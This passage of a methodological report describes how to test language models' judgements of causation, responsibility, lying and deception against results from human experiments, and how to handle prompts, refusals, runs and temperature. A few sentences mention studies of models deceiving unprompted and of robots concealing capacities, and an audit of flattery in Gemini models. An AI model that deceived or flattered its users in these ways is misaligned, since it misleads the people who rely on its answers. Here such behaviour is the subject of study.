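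The formula fails more clearly when an event is certain to happen. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, a 2019 study, Joe wins a dollar if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. As the formula predicts, people rated the green ball as more of a cause when green balls were rarer and as less of a cause when blue balls were rarer. When a green ball was certain, its causal strength should have equalled the probability of drawing a blue ball, according to the formula. The rarity of blue balls should therefore have affected ratings most in this case, but it no longer affected them. For stories like this, a tester should compare a model's ratings with people's, not with the formula's predictions.

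### Blame, accountability and the word "cause"

Alicke explains these effects by arguing that people want to blame the rule-breaker and so exaggerate his part in the outcome. In *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, Samland and Waldmann contrast this with the view that people understand the causal facts the same way whatever the rules. On this second view, norms affect judgements only later, when people select one cause among several, because they prefer to imagine alternatives to what was abnormal. Icard and colleagues' measure fits this second view.

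People may also understand the question differently from the experimenter. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* points out that "cause" can refer either to the mechanism that produced an outcome or to the person accountable for it. Someone who hears the second meaning will name the professor without having any unusual beliefs about pens. *Two types of typicality* assumes, without arguing for it directly, that this is the ordinary meaning of the word when people apply it to someone's actions, and draws two predictions from that assumption. One of Schwenkler and Sievers's participants seems to have used "cause" this way, writing that the professor helped cause the problem because he wasn't supposed to take a pen, and that the assistant was at fault too.

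On Alicke's account, people misjudge causation, while on the accountability account, they correctly answer a question that the experimenter didn't intend. If a manager asks a model what caused a delay, the model might likewise overstate one employee's part in it, or it might interpret the question as being about who should be held accountable, and clearer wording would solve only the second problem.

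Both accounts have trouble explaining deflation. Billy deserves more blame when he ignores an order to stay out of the room, and it is at least as natural to hold him accountable for setting off the alarm. Yet when Suzy's presence would have set it off anyway, people called him less of a cause if he had ignored the order. Judgements about machines are also hard to explain. Gill and colleagues describe a study in which a battery short-circuits if two wires touch it at once. People judged a wire to be more of a cause if it wasn't supposed to touch the battery, though it makes little sense to blame a wire.

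Evidence for the accountability reading comes from experiments that change how people learn about the causes or what the experimenter asks. In one experiment in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, participants learned the causal facts by observing a series of cases instead of reading a summary. This drew attention to the mechanism, and norms no longer influenced their causal judgements.

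Schwenkler and Sievers tested whether norms also affect causal judgements that use a verb other than "cause". They rewrote the pen story so that the professor and the assistant each go to look for a pen, without stating that either takes one. Participants then rated two statements, that Smith caused the problem and that he took a pen from the desk. Taking something is also a way of causing a change, so if norms affected all causal judgements, both ratings might have varied with whether Smith had permission. Only the rating for causing the problem did. Agreement that he took a pen averaged 5.97 when he had permission and 5.82 when he didn't.

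The experiment is weaker evidence than this contrast suggests. Of its 126 participants, 55 failed a comprehension check, so the averages come from only 71 people. Schwenkler and Sievers also acknowledge that the two statements differ in more than the verb. The problem arises from what two people did together, whereas each person takes a pen alone. The theory of imagined alternatives could therefore predict the same result. Their further experiments used other verbs and addressed some of this concern. In many cases norms had no effect, and where they did, the verb itself was negative in tone.

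To separate the explanations more cleanly, a tester could keep the outcome the same and vary only what the statement says about the professor's part in it. Three statements would do:

- Professor Smith caused the desk to run out of pens.
- Professor Smith is accountable for the desk running out of pens.
- Professor Smith's taking a pen contributed to the desk running out of pens.

If people or models take "cause" to mean "is accountable for", a rule against taking pens should raise the first two ratings by similar amounts and not change the third. If they exaggerate the professor's part because they blame him, the third should rise as well. The third could also rise under the theory of imagined alternatives, so these statements can't distinguish that theory from Alicke's account. To distinguish them, the tester needs a disjunctive version, such as one in which there are two pens and the desk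 counts as "out" when it has fewer than two. Blame should still raise the professor's rating in that version, but under the theory of imagined alternatives the rating should fall.

Each statement should go to a different group of people, and to a model in a new session, because someone who sees "caused" beside "is accountable for" may interpret "caused" more narrowly than usual. A useful addition is a version in which the professor breaks the rule by opening the pen drawer but takes nothing. Nobody should call him a cause of the shortage, and a model that does is reacting to the broken rule alone.

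### Sharing responsibility within a group

Researchers can also ask about responsibility directly. A formal definition comes from *Responsibility and blame*, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which makes a person's responsibility depend on how close he or she came to making the difference. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person, the degree of responsibility is

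1 / (k + 1)

When a motion passes by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters in favour could have stopped it by voting the other way, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. When it passes by 11 votes to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice decided the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. In the pen story, the professor and the assistant each score 1 if the shortage requires both acts and 1/2 if either is enough, regardless of the rules about pens.

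People's judgements follow Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation, describes an experiment in which members of a team counted triangles. A modified version of the definition predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did, and better than a model based only on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

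But people don't judge only by what the outcome depended on. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* concerns two people whose actions, one after the other, lead to a death. Participants put the chance of the death at 14.8% without the first person and at 22.6% without the second. They therefore saw the first as more necessary, yet tended to rate the second as more of a cause and more blameworthy.

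In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) asked three language models about people working together on a task. The models assigned responsibility to each person in one experiment and rewards in another. The researchers compared the answers with seven existing cognitive models, which are theories of how people make such judgements that are precise enough to yield predictions. The language models mostly judged by force, meaning how much each person actually did, whereas people took account of effort, both how hard someone tried and how hard they could have tried.

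Judging by force and judging by effort can lead to different conclusions, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben try to push a car out of a ditch, which takes 900 newtons of force. Ana can push with up to 800 newtons and Ben with up to 400. Each pushes with 400, and the car doesn't move. They are equally responsible for the failure if judged by force, but Ana is more responsible if judged by effort, because she used half her strength and Ben used all of his. Only Ana could have supplied the missing 100 newtons, and she could have done so easily.

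Xiang and colleagues connect the models' answers with production accounts of causation. On these accounts, a cause is whatever actually brings about the outcome, as a push moves a car, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Someone who applied such an account strictly would treat the professor and the assistant alike, since each removed one pen. So if a language model names the professor as the cause in the pen story but divides responsibility for a team's failure by how much force each member exerted, it is not applying one standard. Researchers could check for this by giving the same model both kinds of story.

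*Actual or counterfactual?* (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten language models from three companies. These models also relied mainly on force, but their answers differed from people's only when the team failed, perhaps because unused strength matters more after a failure. If Ana and Ben's car had needed only 700 newtons, they would have freed it, and nobody would have had reason to ask whether Ana could have pushed harder.

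Because of this asymmetry, a test made up mostly of stories about successes would make the models look more like people than they are. In practice, someone is more likely to ask a model who was responsible after a project fails than after it succeeds. Both studies date from 2025, and there seems to be no published replication with 2026 models.

A model that overlooks effort may still understand how the causes work. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), language models, like people, judged an effect to be more probable when more of its causes were present. This judgement requires some understanding of how causes combine, but not a view about who is responsible for the result.

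A matched pair for effort could change only one detail of Ana and Ben's story, lowering the greatest force Ana can exert from 800 newtons to 400. She and Ben would push exactly as hard as before, so a model that judges responsibility only by the force applied should give the same answer to both versions. People should hold Ana less responsible in the second, because she was already pushing as hard as she could. The tester should also ask, in a separate session, whether Ana could have pushed harder. If a model answers this correctly but still gives the same responsibility judgement in both versions, it can identify her spare strength but doesn't use it when judging responsibility.

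## Testing judgements of lying and deception

To deceive people is to intentionally make them believe something false. Judgements of deception therefore involve both intention and causation, and judgements of lying also depend on what the speaker said. Under the standard philosophical definition, people lie when they say something they believe to be false and intend the listener to believe it. Wiegmann and Willemsen (2017) set out to revise this definition in *How the truth can make a great lie*.

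A typical lie has four features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, the speaker intends to deceive the listener, and the speaker asserts the statement instead of only hinting at it. The standard definition doesn't require the statement to be false, so a lie can happen to be true. Misleading someone is trying to give them a false belief without asserting it, while deceiving someone is succeeding in giving them a false belief by any method. Ordinary people may make these distinctions differently, so researchers test their judgements with stories that leave out one feature at a time.

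### Coleman and Kay's eight stories

Coleman and Kay (1981), in *Prototype Semantics*, suggested that people decide whether something is a lie by comparing it with a typical lie, rather than by checking a list of requirements. A typical lie is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker tells it in order to deceive. The more of these elements a case has, the better an example of a lie it is. Coleman and Kay wrote a story for each of the eight combinations of elements present or absent.

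Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, repeated the experiment with stories that stay close to the originals. In the first, Mail has eaten a cake that Yuli wanted to serve to guests, and he denies it when she asks. His answer has all three elements, since it is false, he believes it is false, and he means to deceive her. In another, a nurse who has mixed up two patients' charts tells the doctor the wrong operation. The statement is false, but the nurse believes it and doesn't mean to deceive. Rina, who hasn't studied for a maths test, tells her mother she is sick and then turns out to have a fever. She believes her statement is false and means to deceive, but it is true. Sandi calls his boss's dismal dinner party terrific without expecting the hostess to believe him, so only the intention to deceive is missing.

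After each story, participants said whether the character had lied or that they couldn't tell. They also said how sure they were that other people would agree, and the two answers together gave a score on a seven-point scale. Stories with all three elements scored by far the highest and those with none by far the lowest, according to Coleman and Kay's summary, quoted on hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) reports that the speaker's belief best predicted whether participants called a statement a lie, and that falsity was the weakest predictor. When a speaker said something true but believed it was false and meant to deceive, 70% of participants called it a lie.

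In later replications, speakers of Arabic and Spanish also gave most weight to what the person making the statement believed. Among the 102 Indonesians whose answers Adha analysed, whether the statement was actually false mattered more. Anyone testing a model in Indonesian should compare its answers with those of Indonesian speakers, since *bohong* and "lie" may not mean quite the same thing.

The eight stories differ in characters, setting and stakes as well as in the three elements, so they are not matched pairs. One of them may not have the elements Coleman and Kay intended. A football fan with a ticket for the match phones his boss to say he is sick, and the slight stomach ache he woke up with turns out to be poisoning. Under their scheme, he has no intention to deceive, but many readers will think he does. For those readers, the story has the same elements as Rina's, so their answers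 don't measure the effect of removing the intention.

### Whether a lie has to be false

In *The Truth about Lying* (2015), Turri and Turri used more closely matched stories. Mary has exposed government corruption, and federal agents ask her friend Jacob where she is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is at the grocery store. In one version, he tries to protect her by saying she is at the grocery store, and so tells the truth by accident. In the other, he honestly tells them she is at her brother's house, which is false.

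The researchers asked some of their 170 American participants whether Jacob had lied and the others whether he had told the truth. The two questions gave similar results. When his statement was dishonest but true, 78% said that he had lied or that he hadn't told the truth, compared with 8% when it was honest but false. These answers fit the standard definition of lying.

Turri and Turri suspected that the question had produced this result. Someone who thinks that Jacob didn't quite lie may still answer "yes", because "no" would seem to excuse him. Adams and Steadman made a similar argument about the chairman who harms the environment. Or participants may have described the situation as it looked to Jacob, who thought he was lying.

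A second experiment therefore let 167 people choose from four descriptions, including that Jacob "tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie". For the dishonest but true statement, 88% chose this answer, and only 2 of 41 people said he had succeeded in lying. In a third experiment, 80 people read that Jacob had made either a true or a false dishonest statement. They had to say either that he tried to lie and actually did, or that he tried to lie but only thinks he did. Of those who read the true statement, 10% said he had actually lied, compared with 90% of those who read the false one. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie must be false.

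In *Lying despite telling the truth* (2016), Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann replied that these results are compatible with the standard definition once one considers how people interpret questions in conversation. They argued that people don't normally separate trying to lie from lying. When a questionnaire makes them do so, they look for a difference between the two, and the obvious one is whether the statement is true. The third of the earlier experiments was especially open to this objection, because participants had to state whether Jacob's words were "objectively" true or false on the same screen as the main question. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann also ran three experiments of their own, which supported the definition.

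The word "failed" is also ambiguous. When Jacob's statement is true, he gives Mary away, so he fails both to say something false and to deceive the agents. Participants may have meant only that his plan went wrong. A tester could check this with a version in which Jacob falsely says that Mary is at her brother's house and the agents don't believe him. If people still choose "tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", they are judging whether he deceived anyone.

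In a later paper, *Lying, Fast and Slow*, Turri and Turri returned to simpler answer choices. In one experiment, 47 people judged as quickly as they could whether short sentences such as "Samantha lied" were accurate. They took about 1.3 seconds when her dishonest statement was false and 1.5 seconds when it was true. In another, 125 people had to think for at least thirty seconds before answering yes or no, and expected they might have to justify their answer. The table compares how often people in these experiments called a dishonest statement a lie.

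| Experiment | Answer format | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Truth about Lying*, first | Yes or no | 78% | Not tested |
| *The Truth about Lying*, second | Four options, including a failed lie | 5% | 95% |
| *The Truth about Lying*, third | "Actually did lie" or "only thinks he lied" | 10% | 90% |
| *Lying, Fast and Slow*, first | Quick yes or no | 59% | 90% |
| *Lying, Fast and Slow*, second | Yes or no after thirty seconds | 58% | 94% |

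When asked a yes/no question, most people call a dishonest statement a lie even when it is true, though more do so when it is false. Turri and Turri now think the best explanation may be that people compare cases with a typical lie. On this view, lies are typically false but don't have to be, just as birds typically fly but penguins are still birds. They don't rule out other explanations, including that "lie" has more than one ordinary meaning.

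The answer format matters more to a tester than the dispute does. If a model calls Jacob's true statement a lie in 10% of runs, its answers match people's when the options include "only thinks he lied", but differ from most people's when the only options are yes and no.

### Lies that nobody believes

A bald-faced lie is one that both the speaker and the listeners know to be false. In Kneer's example, Sally is married and having an affair with Sue, and everyone at their office knows. As she leaves the Christmas party with Sue, Sally says she is going home and will drop Sue off on the way. She can't expect to fool anyone, so she doesn't seem to intend to deceive. If her statement is still a lie, the standard definition of lying, which requires an intention to deceive, is wrong.

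Jörg Meibauer in 2016, and Ronja Rutschmann and Alex Wiegmann in 2017, gave people stories in which the speaker was meant to have no intention to deceive. Most called the statements lies, as critics of the view that lying requires this intention had expected. But according to Kneer, they also said that the speaker intended to deceive, so their answers don't show that someone can lie without this intention.

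A better story would give the speaker some other reason for making the statement. For example, she might refuse to admit something aloud because the admission could be used against her in court. The tester should still ask whether she intended to deceive anyone, and look separately at the people who say she did not.

### True statements that mislead

People usually assume that an answer is relevant and complete, so a speaker can mislead them with a true statement. In an experiment by Wiegmann and Willemsen, Jane has met her ex-fiancé Steven at work. Her jealous partner, Peter, asks whether she saw Steven that day, and she replies, "Steven has been sick the whole week." This is true, but Steven came to work anyway. Of 104 British participants, 81% agreed that Jane had lied. Coleman and Kay had used almost the same exchange as their example of a statement that is intended to deceive but is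 neither false nor believed to be false.

Wiegmann and Willemsen tested several ways of misleading someone with the truth, using different participants for each. Every experiment had one story about Jane and another about Nick, a car salesman. In one of Nick's stories, he says that his wife, his boss and his first love are all happy with the size of a car's boot. The customer doesn't realise that all three are the same woman. The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed that Jane or Nick had lied.

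| What the speaker does | Jane | Nick |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the subject | 30% | 56% |
| Tells half the truth | 65% | 69% |
| Gives an irrelevant answer that seems relevant | 81% | 76% |
| Uses ambiguous descriptions | 83% | 80% |
| Answers a different sense of the question | 90% | 78% |
| Lists events or facts in a misleading order | 74% | 86% |

Wiegmann and Willemsen conclude that people care about the difference between what a speaker believes and what the speaker tries to make others believe, whether the speaker asserts the false claim or only implies it. To check whether participants were saying "lied" only to express disapproval, they gave some participants in the experiment on order four further statements to rate, including that the speaker had deceived the listener and that the speaker's behaviour was morally bad. Adding these statements did not significantly change how much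 participants agreed that the speaker had lied.

This check is reassuring but not conclusive, because participants could agree with every statement and never had to choose between "lied" and "misled without lying". The stories also leave little doubt about the speaker's motives, and participants who saw the half-truth version read that Jane "tells Peter only half the truth". No version contained an outright lie, so it is unclear how much higher agreement would have been if Jane had said "no".

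People seem to distinguish lying from misleading when they can choose either answer. *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) studied questions that take something false for granted, such as a car salesman asking, "Did you know that a racing driver used to own this car?" when no racing driver ever did. Participants judged such questions to be lies even when they could call them misleading or deceiving instead, but they judged merely misleading or deceptive behaviour differently. A test should therefore include both a plain yes/no question and one that offers "misled but did not lie" as an answer.

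### When people think deception is allowed

Calling something deceptive is different from judging it wrong. The deception experiment that Almeida and colleagues ran on language models tests only moral judgements of deception. Neele Engelmann, a co-author, had designed it for people. It uses three stories, each in three versions, in which deceiving someone should seem forbidden, permissible and obligatory respectively.

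In the forbidden version, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was well, but knows he has since died in an accident. The doctor is certain she would want the truth but doesn't want to spend time comforting her. In the permissible version, the doctor wants to let her die peacefully. In the obligatory version, a woman recovering from a heart attack asks her sister the same question. Her son has only broken his leg, but hearing about it now would kill her.

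Participants then chose whether deceiving the woman would be forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Most chose the expected answer in each version, though between 10% and 40% did not. The two models that gave enough usable answers, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, broadly followed the same pattern.

The experiment can't show what people or models count as deception, because the answer options already describe the act as deceiving. It also doesn't separate lying from misleading, since the doctor only wants the woman to believe that her son is fine and hasn't yet spoken. A tester could have the doctor reply "He is fine", which is false, or "I saw him yesterday and he was well", which is true. The tester could then ask whether he lied, to test the concept, and whether he was allowed to say it, to test the moral judgement. The obligatory version would also need rewriting, because it changes the people, the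 illness and the bad news as well as the reason for deceiving.

### Artificial speakers

Kneer tested whether people apply the same concepts to a robot. In the story he used, Ken works at the reception desk of a London hotel and is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. In one version the manager is in her office, and in the other she has gone out without Ken's knowledge. Each of 333 Americans read one of the four combinations of employee or robot and manager in or out.

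When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was true by accident, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had. Asked separately whether Ken intended to deceive the guest and whether he did, roughly three quarters or more said he intended to in every version. Nearly everyone said he had deceived the guest when his statement was false, but fewer than 20% said so when it was true. Most people therefore thought that Ken could lie without deceiving anyone. Participants blamed the robot as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement was true.

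Kneer concludes that people apply the concept of lying to robots in just the same way as to humans. The evidence is strong for false statements but weaker for true ones. For true statements, the difference of 11 percentage points between the human and the robot wasn't statistically significant, but the comparison included only 143 people, too few to rule out a real difference of that size. Participants were also significantly less willing to say that the robot intended to deceive than that the human did. Because the story describes what the robot "knows" and "thinks", participants didn't have to decide for themselves whether a robot can have beliefs.

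Robots can also deceive without saying anything false. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes an experiment in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of deception by a robot. One included lying, in another the robot hid a capacity or internal state, and in the third it suggested one that it lacked. People rated hiding a capacity or state as the most deceptive, and approved of it least.

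Researchers who study models' own behaviour may use a different concept of deception from the people in these experiments. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) defines deception without mentioning intention, because it is unclear whether models have intentions. A model could therefore deceive by this definition while most people would say that it hadn't meant to, and so hadn't lied.

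### A grid of stories for testing a model

The stories below follow Coleman and Kay's plan but all share the same people and setting. Nina is selling her van, and a buyer asks whether it has ever been in a crash. Unless the table gives another reply, she answers, "No, never." The four middle columns concern the claim that the van has never been in a crash. The last column gives any results from similar stories in the yes/no experiments.

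| Story | Claim is false | Nina believes it is false | She intends to deceive | She asserts it | People who say "lied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outright lie.** The van has crashed and Nina knows it. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90–94% |
| **Accidental truth.** Nina thinks the van has crashed because she has confused it with her brother's. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 58–78% |
| **Honest mistake.** The van crashed before Nina bought it, and nobody told her. | Yes | No | No | Yes | 8% |
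| **Mistaken cover story.** As above, but Nina knows the engine is failing and wants the van to seem sound. | Yes | No | Yes, about the engine | Yes | No figure |
| **Open denial.** The buyer was the other driver, as they both know, and an admission could cost Nina a court case. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Most |
| **Misleading truth.** Nina knows about the crash and truthfully says, "I've never made an insurance claim on it." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 65–90% |
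| **Changed subject.** Nina knows about the crash and says, "Come and look at the new tyres." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 30–56% |
| **Honest truth.** The van has never crashed and Nina knows it. | No | No | No | Yes | Very few |

The mistaken cover story is necessary because changing Nina's belief also means changing what she is trying to deceive the buyer about. If she thinks the van has never crashed, she can't be trying to deceive him about that, but she can still use the claim to deceive him about something else. Coleman and Kay used the same solution in their story of a boy who tries to hide that he is going to play games by naming a shop he wrongly believes is on the way.

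No simple rule reproduces the human answers. A model that calls every false statement a lie will wrongly include Nina's honest mistake. A model that strictly follows the standard definition will count the outright lie and the accidental truth as lies, but miss the open denial and the misleading truth. A model whose judgements are based only on bad intentions will treat changing the subject like an outright lie, although people are much less sure about it.

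To separate lying from deceiving, the tester can add a version of the outright lie in which the buyer doesn't believe Nina. She should still count as having lied, but she hasn't deceived him. As in Kneer's experiment, the tester should ask whether Nina lied, whether she intended to deceive the buyer and whether she did deceive him, but should put each question to the model in a new session. The tester should also ask whether Nina's statement was true or false, to check that the model has followed the story. This check is especially important for the accidental truth, where a model that misses Nina's confusion about the two vans may say she lied because it thinks her statement is false.

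## Putting the stories to a language model

The researcher has to make at least eight choices about how to put the stories to a model: token probabilities or written answers, yes/no or a scale, an immediate answer or one after reasoning, one question per session or several, a persona or none, how to handle refusals, how many runs to take, and what temperature to use. With only two options for each, there are 256 ways to run the same experiment.

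*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), a paper on using models in place of human participants, warns that even the formatting of a prompt can change the results dramatically. A researcher who tries many set-ups and reports the one whose answers are closest to people's may have found that match by chance. It is safer to choose the set-up using a few practice stories and record it before running the real ones.

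### Reading the answer

Token probabilities are the most economical measure, since a single query gives the whole distribution of answers. For a rating from 1 to 7, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how other people's views influence models' moral judgements, calculates the probability of each rating as

P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ₇))

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the digit i as the next token. The average of the seven digits, weighted by these probabilities, can then serve as the model's rating. Suppose a model gives 4, 5 and 6 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one version of a story, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the other. Its average rises from 4.7 to 4.9. At temperature zero it would write "4" both times, and the experimenter would see no effect.

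The formula ignores everything except the seven digits. If a model is 95% likely to begin with "I can't judge that", the formula still produces a rating from the remaining 5%, so the tester should also report the digits' total probability. On a scale from 0 to 10, some models split "10" into two tokens, so the probability of "1" includes answers of 10. Ye and colleagues also cite language tests in which models' token probabilities were inconsistent with the answers they chose.

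Written answers are the better main measure for most purposes, because they are what users see and an experimenter can get them from any model, including one that reasons before it answers. Token probabilities can serve as a supplement where the developer provides them. Measuring written answers takes more queries, however, and *Beyond Sycophancy* left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of one of its three studies because of the cost of sampling its answers at every turn.

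The tester should use yes/no questions or a scale according to which the human study used, for the reason shown by Alicke's two questions about John. If the tester is also collecting new human answers, a scale is usually more informative. A model that firmly answers "yes" to both versions of a story shows no difference between them, but its ratings might be 7 and 9. Some models give almost every story the same few ratings, though, so this is worth checking on the practice stories.

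A tester could also let the model answer freely, without offering options. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) compared this with a fixed choice. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to judge 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to blame the writer, the other party, everyone or no one. When the researchers sent 100 unaltered posts without instructions or options, the verdict changed in 55% of cases. About a fifth of these free answers contained no verdict, and the share that blamed the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered support and practical advice.

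Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because another model sorted the free answers into categories. When two people sorted 100 of them, they agreed on only 66% using all five categories, though they agreed on 89% about whether the writer was at fault. Still, the drop in blame is too large for sorting alone to explain. A fixed question shows how a model judges when asked to. An employer who uses a model to summarise complaints may never ask it to judge, and would need to test the summaries as well.

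### Answering before or after reasoning

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, which changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. For comparison, they measured how often a model's verdict changed when they repeated exactly the same request. This "noise floor" averaged 8.3%, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3.

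The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the instructions. The researchers measured the noise floor on all the posts, but the effect of the instructions on a sample balanced by verdict. In half of that sample, GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts changed most easily. So repeating the same question would probably have changed more than 8.3% of the verdicts in that sample.

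Many newer models can reason at length before they answer, and a tester can turn this on or off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared the two settings in five models available in spring 2026, using 100 moral scenarios. Reasoning changed the yes/no verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. These changes are small, but all five models already agreed on 79 of the scenarios without reasoning. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 agreed with it, though this increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran.

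The amount of reasoning also varies widely among models tested "with reasoning". On the lightest setting that Madur used, Claude produced an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per question and Qwen3.5 produced 2,639. Reasoning does not guarantee stable answers either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older reasoning models and found that 19.4% of the models' verdicts changed with the instructions, not much less than for models that answered immediately.

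Participants in most story experiments answer without writing anything first, so the closest equivalent is a model's immediate answer. But people who use reasoning models get the answer the model gives after reasoning. A tester should test the model both with and without reasoning and report the results separately, along with the amount of reasoning, instead of choosing whichever answers are closer to people's.

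### Sessions and personas

A model predicts each answer from the text of the session so far, including its own earlier answers, so each question should normally have its own session. When the human participants answered both questions on one page, as in the German survey, the tester can also ask both in one session, in the same order, and see whether the answers differ from those in separate sessions.

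Within a single reply, what the model writes first can also influence what it writes later. Madur's prompt asked for a verdict in words, a yes/no judgement, a confidence rating, an ethical framework, a short explanation and a principle. Because the verdict came first, the explanation could not influence it when the model answered without reasoning first. If the explanation had come first, the model would have judged the case with its own argument already in the context. Worked examples that include ratings can also influence a model, by showing it which part of the scale to use.

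A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a forty-year-old nurse from Ohio. Ye and colleagues describe two views of a model, the first of which supports using personas and the second of which undermines it. Some researchers treat a model as a population, from which different personas draw different members. Others treat it as an individual whose answers should stay the same when irrelevant details change. Someone who wants to know how a model judges by default needs no persona. Nie and colleagues tried personas in *MoCa*, but such a test measures the model's ability to play a part.

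Personas are useful when the human data show how groups differ. The German analysis, for example, predicts a much smaller gap between harm and help for religious immigrant fathers of young children than for native women in management. A tester could describe both groups to a model and check whether its gap changes in the same direction and by a similar amount. Without such figures, the tester could not tell whether the model's answers reflected a real difference or a stereotype. Schröder and colleagues also cite several studies in which personas failed to reproduce the variety of people's answers.

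### Refusals and ranges

Models sometimes decline to answer, reply "between 3 and 5", or say that it depends on what the chairman knew. The tester needs a rule for each case before seeing the results. Taking the midpoint of a range is reasonable. A reply that says the answer depends on some fact should count as no answer if the story omits that fact, and as a probable misreading if the story states it.

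Dropping refusals can create an effect or hide one. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60 of 100 runs, answers "no" in 20 and refuses in 20. Leaving out the refusals gives 75% "yes". Counting them all as "no" gives 60%, and counting them all as "yes" gives 80%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 75%. Asking again until the model answers has the same drawback, since it also discards the refusals.

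Refusals cause the most trouble in matched pairs, because the harmful version of a story may trigger a safety rule that the harmless version does not. If the model then refuses one version more often, it answers the two versions in different proportions of the runs, and comparing those answers no longer measures how differently it judges the two stories.

### Why 283 runs are not 283 people

Experimenters often run a model as many times as the human study had participants. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* used 283 runs per model on the stories by Ngo and colleagues because 283 people had rated them. The researchers varied the answers by drawing a new temperature between 0.85 and 1.15 for each run. They correctly state that the runs do not simulate 283 independent agents. Matching the number of participants also has little value here, because the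 human gap of 3.15 points that they use for comparison came from a different study, in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 stories.

A model given the same prompt 283 times computes the same probabilities each time, so its answers vary only because they are sampled at random. Among 283 people, the variation reflects differences in upbringing, language, experience of company chairmen and how carefully they read. If a model says "yes" in 82% of runs, that figure estimates the probability it gives to "yes" for one prompt at one temperature, rather than the share of a group that holds that view. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes this point statistically, noting that runs in fresh sessions may be independent draws from one model's distribution, but that treating them as participants inflates the sample size.

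In the study with 283 runs, two base models had gaps between harm and help of 0.24 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference between the models is too small to matter in practice, but it was significant at p = 0.010 because the test treated every run as a separate subject. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) notes that experimenters can make any true difference as significant as they like by adding runs. Its researchers stopped adding runs once the effects were stable.

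More stories help in a way that more runs do not. Suppose a tester has S matched pairs and takes R runs of each version. The standard error of the average gap, a measure of its uncertainty, is

SE = √( s²_story / S + s²_run / (S × R) )

where s_story is how much the model's true gap varies from pair to pair, and s_run is how much the measured gap in one pair varies from run to run. Say that s_story is 2 points and s_run is 0.5. With ten pairs and one run of each, the standard error is 0.65. Taking 283 runs of each lowers it only to 0.63. Forty pairs with one run each bring it down to 0.33, with far fewer queries.

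*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, includes a real example of the correction. It has 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, with a correlation ρ of 0.171. The standard adjustment, which *GYROval* (2026) sets out for tests of models, is to divide the number of responses by

1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the average number of responses per prompt, here about 25. The result is 5.15, so the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the original confidence intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been. *GYROval* also passes on simpler advice, which is to average the runs for each question first and calculate the standard error from those averages. In a story experiment, the matched pair takes the place of the question.

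The number of runs needed therefore depends on how precisely the tester needs to know the answer to each story. For a yes/no question, 100 runs give a margin of error of at most ten percentage points. For ratings that hardly vary, ten runs may be plenty.

### Choosing the temperature

With yes/no questions, the temperature can change the size of an effect as well as the spread of the answers. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.55 for the harmful version and 0.45 for the helpful one, a gap of 10 percentage points. The same slight preference produces a gap of about 20 points at temperature 0.5, and 100 points at temperature 0, where the model answers "yes" to every harmful version and "no" to every helpful one.

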